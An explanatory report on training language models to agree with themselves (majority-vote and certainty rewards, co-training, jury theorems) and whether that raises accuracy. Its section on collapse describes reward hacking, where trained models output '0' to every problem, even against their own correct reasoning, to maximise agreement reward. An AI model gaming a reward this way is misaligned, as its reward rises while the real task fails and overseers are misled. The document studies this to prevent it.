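# Enforcing consistency among a language model's beliefs to make them more accurate

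## Beliefs, consistency and accuracy in a language model

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A model often contradicts itself. It may answer a question differently on a second try, reject its own answer when a user asks it to check, or accept two claims that cannot both be true. At least one of two contradictory claims must be false, so a contradiction reveals an error even to someone who doesn't know the right answer. Several research groups have therefore tried to train models to stop contradicting themselves, without supplying correct answers, and then measured whether the models became more accurate.

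### Training and sampling

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the network's parameters, its internal numbers, to make it better at predicting the next word (or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Most of the model's ability to handle facts, arithmetic and argument comes from this stage. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of material chosen for a purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, this material consists of inputs paired with desired outputs, and the training raises the probability that the model assigns to each desired output given its input.

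Reinforcement learning does without the desired output. The model produces an answer of its own, some scoring procedure attaches a number to it, the reward, and the update makes highly rewarded answers more probable. Since software draws each answer at random from the model's probabilities, the same question can yield many different answers, and several common methods depend on this. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of the field, describe a widely used scheme that samples a group of answers to one question and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

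advantage of an answer = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model samples eight answers, and an answer key gives a reward of 1 to the six correct ones and 0 to the two wrong ones. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. The update makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The formula doesn't depend on where the rewards come from, so the most frequent answer can replace the answer key. Rewards then depend only on whether an answer matches the most frequent one.

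### What "belief" means here

In this report, a model's belief is the answer it gives to a question or the probability it assigns to a claim. This use of the word does not assume that the model has inner experience. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a similar behavioural definition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes P if it consistently outputs P, or text that fits with P, when asked directly.

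Some philosophers require more than this before attributing beliefs to a model. A state can carry information without being a belief, because beliefs are subject to a particular standard of correctness. This is a difficulty for the easy argument for attributing beliefs, which *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out: a model that reliably names Paris as the capital of France seems to know that fact, and knowledge is a kind of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four tests for whether an internal state counts as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model in producing its output. Training on consistency does not require settling this dispute, but it does require a model's answers to be coherent enough that there is something definite to make consistent.

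Strong models' responses to different prompts apparently reflect a single underlying degree of belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave a range of models 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Three of the prompts asked for a probability in some form, and thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet at stated odds. Smolin and Wilder then fitted a single hidden number to each case, representing the model's degree of belief, and tested whether the number inferred from some responses predicted the others. For the most capable models, it ranked cases in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In the best models, the response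 to a single direct request for a probability provided over 90 percent of this predictive power. Weak models did much worse on both measures.

A belief in this sense still depends on what comes before the question. Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason in writing before giving a probability, and sampled several pieces of reasoning for each case. Neither model was the strongest in the study. About half of the variation in the final probabilities came from which piece of reasoning the model produced.

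Wording also affects a model's responses, though how much depends on the model and the task. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), paraphrasing school science questions lowered two small models' accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models how confident they were in fixed answers to 100 trivia questions. Switching to an equivalent prompt moved the stated confidence across a cut-off of 0.8 in 4 to 9 percent of cases. Repeating the same prompt may not reveal this sensitivity. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models picked nearly the same genes from a dataset every time they received one prompt, but made a different selection when they received a similar one. The two prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so wording may not be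 the whole cause.

The newest models seem less sensitive to how a question is worded. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four recent models on one kind of decision, using 262 prompts and checked paraphrases of them, and found no statistically reliable shift in any model. Smolin and Wilder likewise found that presenting the same choice as a bet, a threshold or a pair of costs made little difference to the strongest model they examined in detail. But *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that probabilities collected in separate conversations often break the rules of probability, even though stronger models mostly follow those rules within a single conversation. It is therefore safest to treat every belief as specific to the prompt used to elicit it.

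### Four kinds of agreement

A model is consistent when its answers, evaluations or probabilities do not contradict each other under a stated rule. Coherence is how well a set of beliefs fits together. It requires at least consistency, and some definitions add that each belief should be predictable from the rest. Accuracy is agreement with the correct answers, measured as the share of questions answered correctly or by a scoring rule for probabilities. A gold label is a correct answer supplied from outside the model, and a pseudo-label is an answer produced by the model itself and treated as correct in training.

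A language model can easily be consistent without being accurate. Meyer and colleagues found a few cases of this when they drew three further answers to each of their trivia questions. All three repeated the same mistake in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other model's eight.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a general form for training on consistency. Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning score each answer separately. A consistency objective scores a group of inputs and the model's outputs together, giving 0 if they satisfy a rule and −1 if they don't. The rule has the form "if the inputs stand in relation R, the outputs must stand in relation S". For paraphrases, R is "these ask the same question" and S is "these give the same answer". An advantage of this score is that it needs no gold labels, but a model can also get a perfect score in useless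 ways, for example by giving answers so cautious that they never conflict. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend combining consistency with ordinary training objectives, or at least limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point.

Researchers have trained models on four kinds of agreement. The simplest is agreement between repeated answers to the same question. Training rewards each sampled answer that matches the most frequent one, which serves as a pseudo-label. Yang and colleagues point out that this pseudo-label reflects the model's current tendencies and is not independently guaranteed to be correct.

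Another kind of consistency is agreement between a model's answers and its own evaluations. The model acts as a generator when a prompt asks it for an answer, and as a validator when a prompt asks it whether a given answer is correct. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) calls the two roles consistent when the generator gives probability to exactly the answers that the validator accepts. The paper acknowledges that the hope of better accuracy rests on an "intuition".

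Consistency also applies to logically related claims. A model should give a claim and its negation opposite labels, with probabilities that add up to 1. If it labels a claim true, it should also label true whatever follows from that claim.

The remaining kind needs the model to label a whole set of claims. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, show a model all the labels in the set except one and compute the probability it assigns to the missing label. They repeat this for every label and search for the labelling whose labels best predict one another, a property they call mutual predictability.

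### Sixteen labellings, one of them correct

A small example shows how much work a consistency rule can do. Let A be the claim "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and B the claim "sound travels faster in water than in air". Both are true. Add their negations, not-A and not-B, and ask for a label of true or false on each of the four. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible labellings. The rule that a claim and its negation must have opposite labels eliminates 12 of them and leaves these:

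| A | not-A | B | not-B | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | false | 4 of 4 |
| true | false | false | true | 2 of 4 |
| false | true | true | false | 2 of 4 |
| false | true | false | true | 0 of 4 |

The rule eliminates 12 of the 16 possible labellings but gives no reason to prefer any of the four that remain, one of which is wrong on every claim. It also leaves the average number of correct labels unchanged, at two, for someone who picks a labelling at random. But picking from only the consistent four raises the chance of getting every label right from 1 in 16 to 1 in 4, and raises the chance of getting every label wrong by the same amount.

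Adding more claims does not help by itself. Ten claims and their negations can be labelled in 1,048,576 ways, of which 1,024 are consistent and only one is correct. Reversing every label in a consistent labelling gives another consistent labelling, so the one that gets every label wrong is always consistent too. Wen and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested an older method, Contrast-Consistent Search, which looks inside the network for a signal that takes opposite values on a claim and its negation. The method does not determine which value means "true", so they scored both readings against the gold labels and reported the better one.

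Rules that connect different claims eliminate more rows of the table. A rule that A implies B would eliminate the second row but not the all-wrong row. A rule that at least one of A and B is true would eliminate the all-wrong row, but whoever wrote it would have supplied a fact about the world.

A real model does not pick labels at random, because it already has beliefs when the training starts. Suppose A and B are in fact true, and the model labels A, not-A and B true and not-B false. Three of its four labels are correct, and it has one contradiction. Relabelling not-A as false removes the contradiction and raises accuracy to 100 percent. Relabelling A as false gives the same consistency score but lowers accuracy to 50 percent. If training tends to change the weaker of two conflicting beliefs, the outcome depends on whether the model's stronger beliefs are usually the true ones.

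What makes a model settle on the right labelling when the rule allows several? Philosophers have long disputed a related question, whether the coherence of a set of beliefs is evidence of their truth. An example from Wen and colleagues, which has the same structure as the table, points to one possible answer for language models. Two of its four statements are that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the reverse. The other two are that hacking unit tests (making a program pass its checks by cheating) is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. The opposite-labels rule again leaves four labellings. On their account, the model then favours the one that puts honesty and correct code on the harmless side, because it fits the concept of harmlessness the model learned in pretraining.

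### What still comes from outside

Calling consistency the only training signal means that training uses no gold labels. It still depends on a good deal of other input, including someone's choice of questions. Yang and colleagues rank training methods by how much continuing human input they need, and they place rewards based on a model's agreement with itself in the middle, at a level where the tasks still come largely from outside the model. Wen and colleagues, for instance, took thousands of claims from existing collections and fitted each into a template that asks whether the claim is true or false. The choice of collection and the wording of the template already indicate to the model which concept the labels should express.

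The logical rules also come from outside the model. In Wen and colleagues' method, a person provides the function that decides whether two labels conflict. For mathematics, this function treats two different answers to the same problem as contradictory. That is correct for problems with one solution, but for "name a prime number below ten" it would treat 3 and 7 as contradictory and train the model towards a mistake.

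Pretraining contributes by far the most to a model's accuracy. Wen and colleagues assume that pretrained models have already learned concepts such as truthfulness and mathematical correctness, so further training only has to draw them out. Pres and colleagues similarly describe consistency as a constraint on behaviour that a model can already produce. The facts come from text that people wrote, which may even include the test questions with their answers. Wen and colleagues could not rule this out for the Llama models they used, because the pretraining data is not available. They argue that it is unlikely to explain their results, partly because they also trained an assistant on data that was certainly not in its model's pretraining.

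People are still needed after the labelling is done. Wen and colleagues expect that developers who use their method to shape an assistant will still have to write the principles it should follow and check that the model interprets them as intended. Researchers also need gold labels to find out whether these methods have made a model more accurate. Where they have none, as on tasks too hard for people to judge, a model that has become uniformly wrong can get the same consistency score as one that has become more accurate.

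## Training on agreement between repeated answers

Researchers first used agreement between repeated answers without training the model. In 2022, Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, a method that samples several pieces of written reasoning for one question, each ending in an answer, and returns the most frequent answer. The procedure is usually called majority voting, although the winning answer may have far less than half of the votes. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) cites this work as evidence that the most frequent answer is more accurate than a single one.

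Later that year, *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, by Huang and colleagues, used the voted answers as pseudo-labels, fine-tuning the model on the sampled reasoning that led to them. Such methods have usually run for only one or a few rounds, and the labels in each round come from a fixed version of the model. This seems to limit accuracy to that of the vote, because a model that perfectly imitated its own most frequent answers would be exactly as accurate as the vote.

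Reinforcement learning allows a new vote at every training step. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, a version in which the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. Shafayat and colleagues developed the same reward at about the same time, but applied it mainly to ordinary training sets and tested the model on other questions.

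### One training step

A step begins with a batch of questions. For each question, the current model samples n responses, and a program extracts the final answer from each one, a₁ to aₙ. The program counts the answers and takes the most frequent one, m, as the pseudo-label. Each response then gets the majority-vote reward:

r(aᵢ) = 1 if aᵢ = m, and 0 otherwise

The update then works as it does with an answer key. The next step samples answers from the updated model, so a question's pseudo-label can change during training.

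Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question for the vote and used 32 of them for the update. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 questions per step and sampled 32 responses per question, using all 32 for both the vote and the update. They excluded responses without a readable final answer from the vote. The method takes no more compute than training with gold labels, which also needs many samples per question.

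With many samples, the average reward on a question is the probability of the model's most probable answer. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the model always gives the same answer, whatever that answer is.

### An example with two questions

Suppose a model answers question 1 correctly in 40 percent of samples and gives six different wrong answers in 10 percent each. It answers question 2 correctly in 30 percent of samples, gives a common misconception in 50 percent, and gives two other wrong answers in 10 percent each. Suppose also that ten samples for each question match these proportions exactly.

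On question 1, the four correct samples match the most frequent answer, so they get the reward. The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, which gives each correct sample an advantage of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. On question 2, the five samples with the misconception get the reward and have an advantage of +1. The other five, including the three correct ones, have an advantage of −1. If training continues until the model always gives the answer that was most frequent at the start, the results are as follows:

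| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| Share of the most frequent answer before training | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Accuracy after training | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Share of the most frequent answer after training | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Mean accuracy rises by 15 percentage points, but the model now never answers question 2 correctly. Its new accuracy of 50 percent is what voting would have achieved before the training. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SeRL*, say that one purpose of the majority-vote reward is to make a single response after training as accurate as a vote among many.

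In this simple picture, accuracy after training equals the share of questions whose most frequent answer was correct before training. Training therefore helps only if that share is higher than the original accuracy of a single sampled answer. With one question like the first and three like the second, mean accuracy would fall from 32.5 to 25 percent, while agreement would rise to 100 percent.

Taking more samples doesn't help with question 2. The correct answer beats the misconception by luck in about 20 percent of votes among 8 samples, but in only about 3 percent of votes among 64. A larger vote is more likely to pick the model's most probable answer, which is wrong on question 2.

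The vote also discards information. On question 2, it gives a reward of 0 both to a correct answer that appears in 30 percent of the samples and to a wrong one that appears in 10 percent. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises majority voting for this, and adds that on hard problems the most frequent answer may reflect a systematic error.

### Rewards for certainty

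Some methods reward a model for being certain instead of counting votes. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compare several of them. At each position in a response, a model assigns a probability p to every token (word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The entropy of these probabilities measures how spread out they are:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and highest when all tokens are equally probable. An entropy reward is the negative of the average entropy over a response. Self-certainty instead measures how far the probabilities are from uniform. For a vocabulary of V tokens, it is the average over the response of

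KL(U ‖ p) = Σ (1/V) log[(1/V) / p]

With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 50 and 50 percent give an entropy of 0.69 and a self-certainty of 0. At 90 and 10 percent, entropy is 0.33 and self-certainty is 0.51. As one probability approaches 100 percent, entropy falls to 0 and self-certainty grows without limit. Rewarding low entropy or high self-certainty therefore encourages concentrated probabilities, as rewarding the majority answer does.

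Another reward of this type is the log-probability of the response, whose average over many samples is the negative of the entropy. If each answer in the two-question example is a single token, the rewards on question 2 are log 0.5 = −0.69 for the misconception, log 0.3 = −1.20 for the correct answer, and log 0.1 = −2.30 for each of the other wrong answers. The average reward is −1.17, so an update would make the misconception more probable and the correct answer slightly less probable. The correct answer loses less probability than it does under a majority vote, but as the misconception gains probability, the average reward rises and the correct answer's reward falls further below it.

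He et al. call this effect sharpening and argue that all rewards derived only from the model's own outputs produce it. Such rewards strengthen the model's initial preferences, which helps when its initial confidence is correlated with correctness and does harm when it isn't.

Unlike majority voting, a certainty reward needs no final answer that a program can extract and compare, so it can apply to a wider range of tasks. But it acts on every word of the reasoning, whereas a majority vote counts only final answers, so the model can reach them in different ways. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared self-certainty with majority voting on several small models. Training on self-certainty made performance collapse in every setting. A model specialised in mathematics collapsed after about 200 steps of this training but remained stable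 under majority voting.

### The gains in accuracy

Zuo and colleagues tested their method on three sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions. AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, and AMC come from American mathematics competitions. MATH-500 has 500 problems of mixed difficulty, and GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The researchers trained each model separately on each set, without the answers, and then measured its accuracy on the same set. The table gives the average percentage of correct responses before and after training for four of the models. The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

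| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains in mathematics are large, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on sets it had not trained on. The gains on GPQA-Diamond are small, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.4 points there. The multiple-choice format may be part of the reason, because wrong answers are spread over only a few options and one of them can win the vote more easily.

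Some models also exceeded the supposed ceiling. On AMC, a 1.5B model's single answers after training were more than 20 points more accurate than its voted answers before training. The two-question example can't produce this result because it treats each question separately. In a real model, learning from one question can change the answers to another, so the correct answer may become the most frequent where it wasn't before. Zuo and colleagues also credit the repeated voting, since a better model produces better pseudo-labels. But when Shafayat and colleagues took all their pseudo-labels from the original model, they got about the same accuracy as with new votes at every step. Fresh labels may therefore matter less than what the model learns across questions. Even training on wrong votes can help, because the update makes many other wrong answers less probable.

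Part of the improvement probably comes from giving readable answers more often, not from better mathematics. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 into five levels of difficulty and trained a 1.5B model on each level. Before training, its accuracy was 25.9 percent on the easiest level, 36.3 percent on the middle one and 22.3 percent on the hardest. If mathematics had been its only weakness, it should have done best on the easiest problems. Training raised accuracy on that level to 71.2 percent and cut the average response from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the model had probably been failing many easy problems because it didn't finish with a readable answer. Consistency training can correct this, but that is different from teaching the model to solve problems that were too hard before. On the hardest level, accuracy rose only to 39.2 percent.

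Rahman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes improved a model as much as gold labels did. An improvement under a majority-vote reward therefore does not by itself show that the votes were informative.

Comparing majority-vote rewards with rewards based on gold labels is a better test. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of competition-style problems and tested it on problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. At its best, training with the majority-vote reward roughly doubled the original model's accuracy. With two of the training sets, it matched the best results from gold labels. With the third, DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it reached about 75 percent of the final accuracy that gold labels gave.

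Fang and colleagues report smaller gains. Starting from 500 problems, their models wrote further problems and trained on them with majority-vote rewards. After three rounds, a 3B Llama model had improved from 47.6 to 52.6 percent on MATH-500, and a 7B Qwen model from 74.2 to 75.8 percent. One round of training with gold labels on 7,500 problems resulted in scores of 49.7 and 74.8 percent, respectively. Both models had already been trained to follow instructions, so they probably had less to gain from learning to present an answer properly.

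On harder problems, training on agreement can fall far short of training on gold labels. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on three of the sets that Zuo and colleagues used.

| Test set | Before training | Majority-vote reward | Gold labels | Share of the gold-label gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.50 | 22.08 | 62.71 | 26% |
| AMC | 33.06 | 52.26 | 82.61 | 39% |
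| MATH-500 | 59.11 | 80.38 | 90.75 | 67% |

The gold-label models were trained on the answers to the test questions, so their scores are an upper limit and not a measure of general ability. The results still fit the two-question example, because the majority-vote reward recovers most of the possible gain where the model is already fairly accurate and much less where it usually fails.

In the same study, agreement and accuracy diverged during training. On AIME 2024, the share of samples that matched the most frequent answer rose much faster under majority-vote rewards than under gold labels and soon reached its limit. Accuracy stopped improving at around step 125. Once all the samples for a question agree, each gets a reward of 1, which equals the mean. Every advantage is then zero, so the question no longer changes the model, and a wrong majority answer stays wrong.

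### Collapse to a single answer

Training on agreement can also lower accuracy. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on DAPO, its accuracy on the test problems at first rose about as fast as it did with gold labels. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then dropped sharply, while training with gold labels kept improving the model. When accuracy dropped, the majority-vote reward jumped and the model's probabilities moved far from those of the original. The model had begun writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Training on an easier set caused a similar collapse after more than two passes through it.

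This behaviour earns the highest possible reward because all the samples for each question agree. It is a case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without getting better at the intended task. The training included a small penalty for drifting from the original model, as Pres and colleagues recommend, but the penalty didn't prevent the collapse.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, warned that a model could earn the majority-vote reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. Rahman and colleagues later observed almost the same behavior when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems, with 16 samples in each vote. Performance improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846 the model was giving 0 as its final answer to every problem. Two responses got the full reward for answering 0, even though the reasoning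 in one had correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose and the reasoning in the other contained the correct formula for a wheel's maximum speed.

Collapse is worse than the outcome in the two-question example, where the model at least becomes fully accurate on question 1. A collapsed model gives wrong answers even to questions on which the correct answer originally had the most votes. A theory that considers each question separately can't explain these errors.

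*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes collapse to the network parameters that all questions share. An update that makes an answer more probable on one question can also make it more probable on others. In the paper's experiments, removing the direction of change that the questions had in common prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it made the model collapse again. Collapse was also more severe with larger training sets and with models whose initial answers had higher entropy. However, the paper also finds that sharpening can generalise from one problem to another, in which case adding data may no longer cause collapse.

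The link with entropy makes sense, because when the other answers are scattered, a stock answer needs few votes to win. In Zuo and colleagues' runs on AIME 2024, the original model's most frequent answer made up only 16.6 percent of the samples on average. If an update made "0" somewhat more probable on every question, "0" could win the vote on questions like these, and the next update would then make it even more probable. Shafayat and colleagues likewise found that collapse came earlier on harder training problems.

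A small training set seems to protect against this collapse. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and saw no collapse. They suggest that the model soon settles on one answer for each problem, and the updates then stop. A large training set keeps supplying new problems on which the samples still disagree, and giving them all the same answer becomes an easy way to raise the reward.

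He and colleagues, a group that includes several of the researchers behind TTRL, systematically studied when collapse begins. Accuracy rose and then fell under every reward they tested that was based only on the model's own outputs. The timing depended mainly on the original model, especially on whether it was more confident when it was correct, and much less on the training settings. They therefore propose using the training step at which a model collapses to measure how much it could gain from reinforcement learning in general. They still consider these rewards useful for training on small sets of test questions.

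The experiments of Rahman and colleagues also suggest that the outcome depends on the original model. Among the models they tested, only the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved under majority-vote rewards without later collapsing. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics even as its reward increased. However, Zuo and colleagues had reported that the same Llama model improved from 43.9 to 61.6 percent on MATH-500. The difference may be due to the length and purpose of the training. Zuo and colleagues made ten passes over the test problems themselves, while Rahman and colleagues trained for longer on 1,024 separate problems.

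Rahman and colleagues got a Llama model of this size to benefit from majority votes by first continuing its pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then fine-tuning it on worked solutions to 43,500 problems. Fine-tuning on the final solutions without the reasoning didn't have this effect. They kept only worked solutions with correct final answers, so the preparation relied on gold labels even though the later reinforcement learning did not.

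### What the safeguards repair

Several methods aim to make majority-vote training safer by preventing collapse, correcting a wrong majority (as on question 2), or both.

Shafayat and colleagues tested three ways of avoiding collapse. One was to stop training early, when accuracy on a small set of problems with gold labels began to fall. Holding out 1 percent of DAPO, about 170 problems, was enough to find a good stopping point, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all the test sets. Early stopping preserves the gains made so far, but it requires some gold labels and doesn't correct majority answers that are wrong.

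Another way to prevent this is to set the pseudo-labels before training, using votes from the original model, and keep them unchanged. A model that starts answering "0" to everything then loses reward, because its new answers can't change the labels. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to the best results with changing labels. On question 2, however, the label would still be the misconception throughout training.

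Their third method trains only on the easiest third of the problems. It prevented reward hacking over three passes through the data and reached about the same accuracy as gold-label training on all of DAPO. The researchers measured easiness either by the original model's accuracy, which requires gold labels, or by agreement (the share of samples that gave the most common answer), which doesn't. Choosing by agreement worked well on DAPO. But in the two-question example, it would select question 2, where 50 percent of the samples give the misconception, ahead of question 1, where 40 percent give the correct answer.

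Other filters based on agreement have the same weakness. Fang and colleagues kept only problems where the most frequent answer's share fell between a lower and an upper limit, and found that removing this filter led to reward hacking. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, because a weak majority is often noise. It also gives some answers negative labels, so the model can rule them out without settling on one answer too early. Strict thresholds avoid rewarding answers that lead by chance, but a common misconception can pass them more easily than a correct answer with modest support.

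Yang, Xia and colleagues try to slow the convergence. They give a question less weight in the update if the model produces very few different answers to it. They also use the model's confidence in each response, collected during training, to choose the pseudo-label. Compared with the ordinary majority-vote reward, the two versions of their method added 0 and 1.46 points on AIME 2024, and 4.97 and 4.22 points on AMC. The better AIME result, 23.54 percent, is still far below the 62.71 percent reached with gold labels, so keeping a model's answers varied apparently does little to help it identify the right one.

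The reasoning before an answer can also be checked for consistency. Zhang and colleagues divide each response into steps and, after each step, compute the probability the model assigns to the final answers it gave in other samples. The reward is higher if the response's own final answer is already the most probable after most steps, and lower if a different answer is more probable until late in the reasoning. On MATH-500, this method raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy from 47.0 to 51.2 percent, compared with 51.8 percent for training with gold labels. It might also discourage responses like the one about the sugar solution, whose reasoning points to 68.4 grams but whose final answer is 0. But the reasoning behind a misconception can be consistent, and this reward would then reinforce the misconception too.

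Correcting a wrong majority answer more reliably requires evidence from outside the model's own answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and uses an external tool to check answers and correct the vote. This could resolve question 2 if a tool can test the misconception, such as a mistake in a calculation, but consistency is then no longer the only training signal. Without such a check, training depends on the most frequent answer being right often enough, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field has lacked a formal account of when a model's own pseudo-labels are reliable.

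## Independent errors and shared errors

Errors cancel in a majority vote only if the voters make different mistakes. Two votes have independent errors if learning that one is wrong doesn't change the probability that the other is wrong. A shared error has a common cause that affects many votes. Comparing those votes doesn't expose the error, because they agree.

### The jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 how much independence can achieve. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that all voters have the same probability p of being right, that p is above one half, and that the votes are independent. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the number of voters (taking odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. For n voters it is

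P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. If 15 voters are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right about 79 percent of the time.

Now suppose that each voter is right 80 percent of the time on three quarters of the questions and never on the rest. Each voter's overall accuracy is still 60 percent, but the majority can't be right on more than 75 percent of the questions, however many voters there are.

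| Number of votes | 60% on every question | 80% on three quarters, 0% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 67% |
| 15 | 79% | 75% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |

In the right-hand column, knowing one vote helps predict the others. If one voter is right, the question must be among the easier three quarters, so another voter has an 80 percent chance of being right. If one voter is wrong, that chance is 30 percent.

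Voters don't have to influence each other for this to happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against inferring independence from a secret ballot, because voters usually share evidence, concepts and circumstances. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors often vote on the same evidence, so their votes have more in common than the fact of guilt or innocence. If that evidence is misleading, a larger jury will be misled too. Repeated samples from a language model are an extreme case, because they all come from the same parameters and the same question, even though the software draws each one separately.

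For any single question, the samples are independent, and a large vote returns the model's most probable answer. The theorem also assumes that each vote is more likely to be right than wrong, which fails on any question where the model favours a wrong answer. Averaged over many questions, the model may be right more than half of the time, but then its votes are no longer independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. It gives a revised theorem in which votes are independent once their common causes are fixed, and competence varies from case to case. As the number of votes grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of cases in which the common causes make the correct answer more likely, plus half the share in which they make both answers equally likely.

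Average accuracy above one half therefore doesn't guarantee that voting helps. Suppose a model answers two-option questions and is right 40 percent of the time on four fifths of them and always right on the rest. Its average accuracy is 52 percent, but a majority vote over many samples would be right only on the remaining fifth, for an accuracy of 20 percent. The revised theorem excludes such cases by requiring that competence exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount.

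### What disagreement reveals about error

Without gold labels, nobody can observe how often two predictors are wrong, but it is easy to observe how often they disagree. On a question with two possible labels, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, then

disagreement = e₁ + e₂ − 2 × P(both wrong)

If two predictors make independent errors at rates e₁ and e₂, the probability that both are wrong is e₁ × e₂. On yes-or-no questions, two such predictors with 10 percent error each are both wrong on 1 percent of cases and disagree on 18 percent. If half of each predictor's errors are shared, they disagree on 10 percent, and if all are shared, they never disagree.

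If two predictors err independently and each is wrong less than half of the time, their rate of disagreement is also an upper bound on each error rate. This is because the disagreement rate minus e₁ equals e₂(1 − 2e₁), which can't be negative, and the same holds with e₁ and e₂ swapped. For example, two such predictors that disagree on 2 percent of cases are each wrong on at most 2 percent. Training them to agree would therefore make them more accurate, as long as their errors stayed independent.

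Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, proposed a way to use this kind of agreement. They wanted a program to recognise the home pages of university courses. Each page can be described by the words on it or by the words in links to it from other pages. In co-training, one predictor uses only the words on the page and the other uses only the words in the links. Each predictor labels the new pages it is most confident about, and both then train on all of these labels.

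The experiment used 1,051 pages from four computer science departments, with a quarter held out for testing. Training started from 12 gold labels and ran for 30 rounds. Co-training reduced the error of the two predictors combined from 11.1 to 5.0 percent, averaged over five splits of the data. Labelling every page as "not a course" would have given an error of 22 percent. The page predictor's error fell from 12.9 to 6.2 percent, but the link predictor's fell only from 12.4 to 11.6 percent, perhaps because links contain so few words.

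Blum and Mitchell also proved that a weak initial predictor can be improved to any desired accuracy using only unlabelled examples. The proof assumes that the categories can be learned from randomly mislabelled examples and that the two descriptions are independent given the true category. Under the second assumption, the link predictor's mistakes are unrelated to the words on the page, so they are random noise for the page predictor and average out over many pages. But if the link predictor mistook every seminar page for a course page, the page predictor would learn the same mistake.

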